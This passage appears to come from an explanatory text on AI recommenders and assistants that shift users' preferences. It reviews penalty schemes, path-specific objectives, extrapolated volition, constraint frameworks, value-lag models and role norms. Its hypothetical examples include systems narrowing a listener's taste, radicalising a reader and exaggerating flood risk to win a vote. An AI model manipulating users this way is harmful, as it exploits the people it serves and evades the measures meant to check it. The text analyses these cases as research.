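A recommender that gains by changing its users will stop doing so if each change costs it more than it brings in. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, worked out such a penalty two years before the comparison of eight objectives. Their method has three steps:

1. A model studies records of what a site showed its users and what they chose, and learns to predict how their preferences develop.
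2. The designers try out a new recommender on this model before real people use it.
3. They score each recommendation by the user's current preferences, by the ones she started with, and by the ones she would have developed if the site had shown her random items. They then train the recommender to maximise the sum of the three scores.

The random feed stands in for the inaction baseline.

The music service from earlier could get its listener to finish 8 songs in 10 by finding better ones, or 9 in 10 by getting her used to one undemanding style. Suppose she would rate the undemanding songs at only 5 with her original taste, and also with the taste she would have developed from a random feed. The undemanding songs then score 9 + 5 + 5 = 19. If she would rate the better songs at 8 with all three tastes, they score 24, and the service no longer gains by narrowing her taste.

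Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users whose preferences drifted towards whatever was convenient given the items they expected to see. Users with particular preferences also behaved more predictably, which made them easier to please. The table gives average scores for 1,000 of these users.

| Judged by | Usual training, one step ahead | Usual training, many steps ahead | Penalised training, many steps ahead |
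|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the system that planned ahead pleased its users most, but it changed their preferences so much that they would have got nothing from its choices under their original preferences. The penalty kept their preferences much closer to where they began.

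The penalised system was trained to maximise the sum, so the rise from 6.33 to 16.05 shows that the training worked, but not that the users were better off. The penalty also reduced the score by current preferences by about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company that earns its money from engagement might disagree.

Designers of a real site cannot observe preferences directly, so they have to infer them from choices by assuming how preferences lead to choices. When Carroll and colleagues trained and judged recommenders using only their learned model, the model still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one. But it put the sum for the unpenalised system, the one that most needed checking, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised system was nearly right.

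Designers also have to choose the baseline, and even a random feed influences people. In the simulation, it moved users towards the region of preferences opposite the one the ordinary recommenders favoured. Carroll and colleagues would rather have used the preferences of someone who could take in all the available content and choose freely among it, but no such person exists to supply the data.

The penalty can also miss losses, because it scores only the items the system recommends. Suppose the listener used to love jazz, but the service stops playing it and she eventually loses interest. If she enjoys the pop songs it plays exactly as much as before, all three scores stay the same. The penalty can discourage good changes too, such as a pupil coming to enjoy mathematics. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback, since they claim only that staying close to a trusted baseline is unlikely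 to go badly wrong.

### Removing the reward for changing people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a system that gains nothing by changing people's preferences but doesn't try to keep them fixed either. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

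They illustrate the idea with an agent that earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent could push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him. Under the new objective, the agent values each route as though the person would stay on the path whatever it did. The short way then looks blocked, so it takes the long way. If he falls in by accident, it will use the short way, because it is free to take an opportunity that it did not create. (It won't help him out of the river, because its objective places no value on where he is.)

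Let *Z(a)* be how a user's preferences would develop if the system took action *a*, and let *U* be the system's total reward. An ordinary system maximises *U*(*a*, *Z(a)*). A path-specific objective instead maximises *U*(*a*, *Z(d)*), where *d* is a default action that the designer chooses. This still rewards the system for serving the user well, but not for any gain that comes from changing her preferences.

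The designer has to say which parts of the world are delicate and how they would develop by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, estimating how preferences usually drift, or treating them as fixed. They also show that some earlier proposals are special cases of their approach, including following the instructions somebody would have written if the system had never been switched on.

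They tested three versions on a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. In the simulation, users became more interested in whatever topics the site showed them. All three versions slowed the change in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even randomly chosen articles caused some change. An accurate recommender causes more change because it keeps showing people the topics they already like.

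The same thing could happen to our listener. Suppose she would finish 8 songs from a varied playlist and 7 from a monotonous one, but a month of the monotonous one would narrow her taste until she finished 9. A path-specific objective keeps scoring the monotonous playlist at 7, so the service plays the varied one. If she would instead finish 8 songs from the monotonous playlist and 7 from the varied one at the start, the service would play the monotonous one, and her taste would still narrow.

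The method is therefore safe only if side effects are unlikely to be harmful, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. A single counterexample can disprove stability, but they know of no way to prove it. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many sides. The persuasion experiments give this some support, since most of the AI's effect on people's views had faded months later, but each person had only one conversation with the AI. Farquhar and colleagues also say stability could fail if the content that most interests someone with a particular outlook also happens to radicalise her.

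Designers usually can't measure *U*(*a*, *Z(d)*) by experiment either. They can observe what happens when the system acts and the user's preferences respond, but not what would have happened if the system had acted and her preferences had developed as though it hadn't. To estimate that, they need a simulation or further causal assumptions, so the estimate depends on how well they have modelled her.

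### What people would want if they knew more

A baseline built on a person's present preferences will include their mistakes. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious standard, coherent extrapolated volition. Under this standard, a very powerful AI system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

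Such a system could not gain by making people easier to please, because its goal would not depend on the preferences they actually end up with. It would also pour away Gertrude's poisoned wine. One of Yudkowsky's aims was to avoid tying the future to whatever the system's programmers valued at the time.

But the extrapolation would itself be a programme for changing preferences, applied to imagined people instead of real ones. Take the resident of the flood-wall town who knows the true risk but gives future people half the weight of present ones. Her imagined self may come to want the wall if she first reads the memoirs of flood survivors, or to want the tax cut even more if she first reads about families who struggled to pay their taxes. Both sets of books could be accurate, so telling the system to give her more knowledge doesn't determine which she should read first or how long she should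 think.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar objection to "laundered" preferences, which researchers have corrected for bias and ignorance. Somebody has to decide what counts as full information, and they can't get the answer from preferences alone.

Requiring agreement is a sensible safeguard against acting on a disputed extrapolation, but it leaves many questions open. If 55 of the 100 residents would want the wall after extrapolation and 45 would not, the requirement isn't met, yet the town must still either build the wall or not.

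The results would also be hard to challenge. A resident who disliked what the system did could always be told that she would approve if she were wiser. She could not check this, because the only evidence about her wiser self would be the system's prediction.

### Five constraints on an assistant

In Kanwal and Tran's framework, an assistant estimates a person's well-being and tries to improve it, but may use only methods that satisfy five constraints. Kanwal and Tran don't try to define the preferences people ought to have. They say people have several layers of preference at once, from passing urges and practical goals to commitments and lasting values.

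| Constraint | What it requires | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers stays below a set total | Satisfying an urge at the expense of a deeper commitment |
| Reflective endorsement | The person has little regret when she looks back at the end | Giving her things she will later reject |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to where a baseline would have taken them | Large or rapid changes |
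| Epistemic integrity | The expected error in the factual beliefs behind her preferences never rises | Winning her over with falsehoods |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it protects her options | Committing her to a wrong guess |

Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences, though the user does not have to hold them. Designers have to choose the limits, the baseline and the ways of measuring conflict, regret and change. Kanwal and Tran leave these choices open on purpose and present the constraints as one possible set.

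The formula for bounded influence first measures how far the system has moved a person by time *t*:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Here θₜ is her preferences at time *t*, π is the system's way of behaving and π₀ is the baseline. E means the average we would expect under each, and *d* is a measure of distance. The constraint then sets two limits:

Σₜ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every *t*

Suppose a resident would otherwise keep giving future people a weight of 0.5, but an assistant raises this by 0.05 a month for six months and then stops. Her monthly distances from the baseline rise from 0.05 to 0.30 and add up to 1.05. If she keeps her new concern, every later month adds another 0.30. With a budget *B* of 2, the assistant exceeds its limit in the tenth month, four months after it stopped influencing her. A tutor whose lessons lasted would break the same rule, but might not if the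 pupils soon forgot everything.

As written, the second limit, δ, restricts the distance from the baseline at any one time, though Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. If δ were 0.2, the assistant's gradual influence would break the rule in the fifth month, but a sudden jump of 0.2 in the first month would be allowed. To limit speed, a designer would have to restrict how much the distance can grow from one month to the next.

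The formula also compares averages, so it can miss changes in opposite directions. If the assistant is equally likely to raise her weight to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2, the average is still 0.5 and the measured influence is zero.

Reflective endorsement has the same problem as the council's second vote. Kanwal and Tran judge what happened by the person's final preferences, which the system may have changed. If a news feed turns Bob into a committed conspiracy theorist, he may have no regrets, and the feed would pass the test. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could require endorsement over a longer period, but this would protect Bob only if the period began before the feed influenced him. A small enough budget for influence could stop the feed from converting him, but his endorsement would then add no protection.

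A system can increase coherence by weakening either side of a conflict. Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food, had an urge that conflicted with her concern for her health. The assistant removed the conflict by soothing away that concern. Kanwal and Tran would be unlikely to approve, since in their example a person revises a practical goal to fit a deeper commitment, but their measure counts only how much the layers disagree.

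Epistemic integrity is the most useful of the five against outright lies, but it can still allow a system to mislead people. Suppose a resident who gives future people half weight thinks the chance of a flood is 5 percent when it is 20 percent. An assistant exaggerates the risk and convinces her it is 32 percent. Her error has fallen from 15 percentage points to 12, so the assistant meets this limit. She now votes for the wall, though she would oppose it if she knew the true risk.

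Kanwal and Tran mention the usual way to measure empowerment, which is by how strongly a person's actions influence what can happen next, but they give no formula of their own. Keeping somebody's options open makes sense when their preferences are unknown. But people sometimes want fewer options, as Alice did, and the system would need fairly strong evidence of that before helping her.

They also concede that comparing the system with no intervention is not enough when a person's existing path involves discrimination, addiction or violence. It would not be enough for the girl who does not want to learn to read. For education, they suggest comparing the system with a human tutor instead. That is a better standard for her, but the designer can choose it only after deciding that she should have a tutor.

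### Why freezing preferences is not neutral

Tomašev and colleagues argue that an assistant designed to keep people's values as they are, perhaps to avoid manipulation, can leave people poorly adapted to a changing world. In their model, described earlier, a user's values lag behind her surroundings by (*v*/*w*) × (1 + *α*/*λ*). Here *v* is the speed at which her surroundings change, *w* is the rate at which she adapts to them, *λ* is the rate at which the assistant learns her values, and *α* is the rate at which it draws her back towards its picture of those values.

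The lag comes from a balance of forces. The assistant's picture is always *v*/*λ* out of date, so it holds her back by *α* × *v*/*λ*. To keep moving at speed *v*, she needs a stronger push from her surroundings, and in the model they push harder only when she is further behind. With *v* = 0.01 and *w* = *λ* = 0.1, the distances are:

| *α* | User behind her surroundings | Assistant behind her surroundings | Gap between user and assistant |
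|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

She might not notice, because the last column shows that the assistant seems to understand her equally well in every row, however far behind she falls. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, since in their model people keep using an assistant as long as it seems to share their values.

They also ran simulations with 1,000 user-assistant pairs, adding social influence and random exploration. The more strongly the assistants influenced people, the worse people did when their surroundings kept changing, and the longer they took to recover from a sudden change. Recovery was especially slow when *α* was above 0.25 and *λ* below 0.1.

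In one run with a very large sudden change, people recovered quickly when *α* was 0.1 but were still far behind when it was 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues describe the 0.5 group as trapped, but the run ended only 120 steps after the change. If the run used the paper's default learning rates, the equations imply that this group still had about 37 percent of the gap left to close by then, compared with 6 percent for the 0.1 group. The paper also proves that the system always settles after a shock, so both groups would eventually recover.

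The effect can spread to institutions that follow public opinion. In an extension of the model, the surroundings are also drawn towards people's average values. If this happens at a rate of 0.1, with the same *w* and *λ* as before, then with *α* at 0 society changes at half the speed that outside events alone would produce, and with *α* at 0.4 it changes at one sixth of that speed.

All these results assume that every set of circumstances has a best set of values, and that people do better the closer they come to it. In a country that was becoming crueller, citizens who quickly learned to be cruel would count as well adapted and dissidents as poorly adapted. An assistant that slowed this change in people's values might then be protecting them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this and give the erosion of human rights as an example of a harmful change.

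The assistant in the basic model also knows only the user's past values, so its influence can do little except slow her down. The finding that any influence is harmful therefore comes largely from the model's setup. They suggest an assistant that reduces its influence when the user falls behind and learns her new values faster. But it would need to know how far behind she was, and therefore which values were best for her. They accept that a real system would have to rely on indirect signs.

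The model gives a good reason to treat preserving people's values as a form of influence. If assistants had reinforced the values of all 100 residents when 60 of them wanted the tax cut, they would have made it harder for anyone to change those residents' minds, even with a good argument.

### Standards that people can give reasons for

Other researchers think designers should ask whether a change in preferences or a system's conduct can be justified, and not only measure how far people's preferences have moved. In her essay series *The Value Change Problem*, the AI researcher Nora Ammann argues that the legitimacy of a value change depends on how it happens, and especially on whether the person can take an active part in it. Her criterion fits the case of Pettigrew's character Giang, who wants to value frivolity more and could ask an assistant to help. It would count against the assistant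 that gradually soothed away Alice's concern for her health.

To apply this standard, a designer would have to decide what taking an active part requires. A reasonable minimum is that the person can notice the influence, question it and stop it. But a persuasive system might make her feel in charge while choosing everything she reads. The standard is also hard to apply to young children, who need other people to shape their values before they can judge that influence for themselves.

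In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles instead of trying to satisfy preferences. A system with a narrow task would follow the norms of that task, and a general assistant would follow those of a good assistant. They think everyone with a stake in these norms should help negotiate them. They don't expect a single standard to suit every system, because people use AI for many purposes and disagree about values.

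This helps distinguish Bob's news feed from Diana's AI trainer, which no objective based on scores alone could do because their numbers were identical. The two have different roles. A trainer's job includes pushing a tired client to exercise, while a news service has no similar permission to turn its readers into conspiracy theorists. Likewise, a therapy chatbot should sometimes question a patient's unhealthy patterns of thought, even if he approves of them.

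The designer still has to decide which role a system has, and some roles are too new to have settled norms. People know roughly what to expect from a therapist but may disagree about whether an AI companion should encourage its user to see other friends. Some established roles also have doubtful norms. Advertisers are supposed to make people want things, so an AI advertiser that did this well would be following the norms of its role. Negotiation could improve such norms, but years of using these systems may already have shaped the preferences of the people negotiating how to regulate them.

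Giving every assistant the same norms also risks pulling groups away from the values that suit their circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues extend their model to assistants that combine each user's values with a fixed set chosen by the developer. Suppose the circumstances of two groups suit values of +1 and −1, and the developer's values are at 0. If *w* is 0.1, *α* is 0.4 and the assistants weight the users' and developer's values equally, the groups end up at about +0.33 and −0.33, even if they never speak to each other. This supports Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' preference for many systems with different standards.

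Role norms may not be enough if the company that runs a system has other aims. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a user who wants meaningful connection. A recommender treats this as engagement, the company counts it as daily users, and the market responds only to quarterly revenue. They therefore propose "full-stack alignment", which means designing AI systems and the institutions around them together to serve what people value.

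For this they want "thick" models of value, which would record people's reasons as well as their rankings. A ranking can show that someone puts honesty above convenience, but not that she values honesty because it makes trust possible. In a ranking, the rejection of slavery also looks like just another change of preference. With a record of reasons, a system might be able to distinguish changes that someone would endorse on reflection from changes caused by pressure or manipulation. In the flood-wall town, it could record that one resident supports the wall because she thinks it unfair to leave her grandchildren with the damage. Her neighbours could argue with that reason, which they can't do with a count of 65 votes.

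Edelman and colleagues describe this approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Designers would also have to decide what counts as a value. The proposal is to include what most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility, and to separate these from addictions and passing fads. But what most people recognise depends partly on the institutions they grew up with. In the society that kept the girl out of school, most people might have considered obedience a proper value for girls. A thick model would record their reasons for keeping her at home, which the visiting teacher could then answer, but it would not settle whether they were right.
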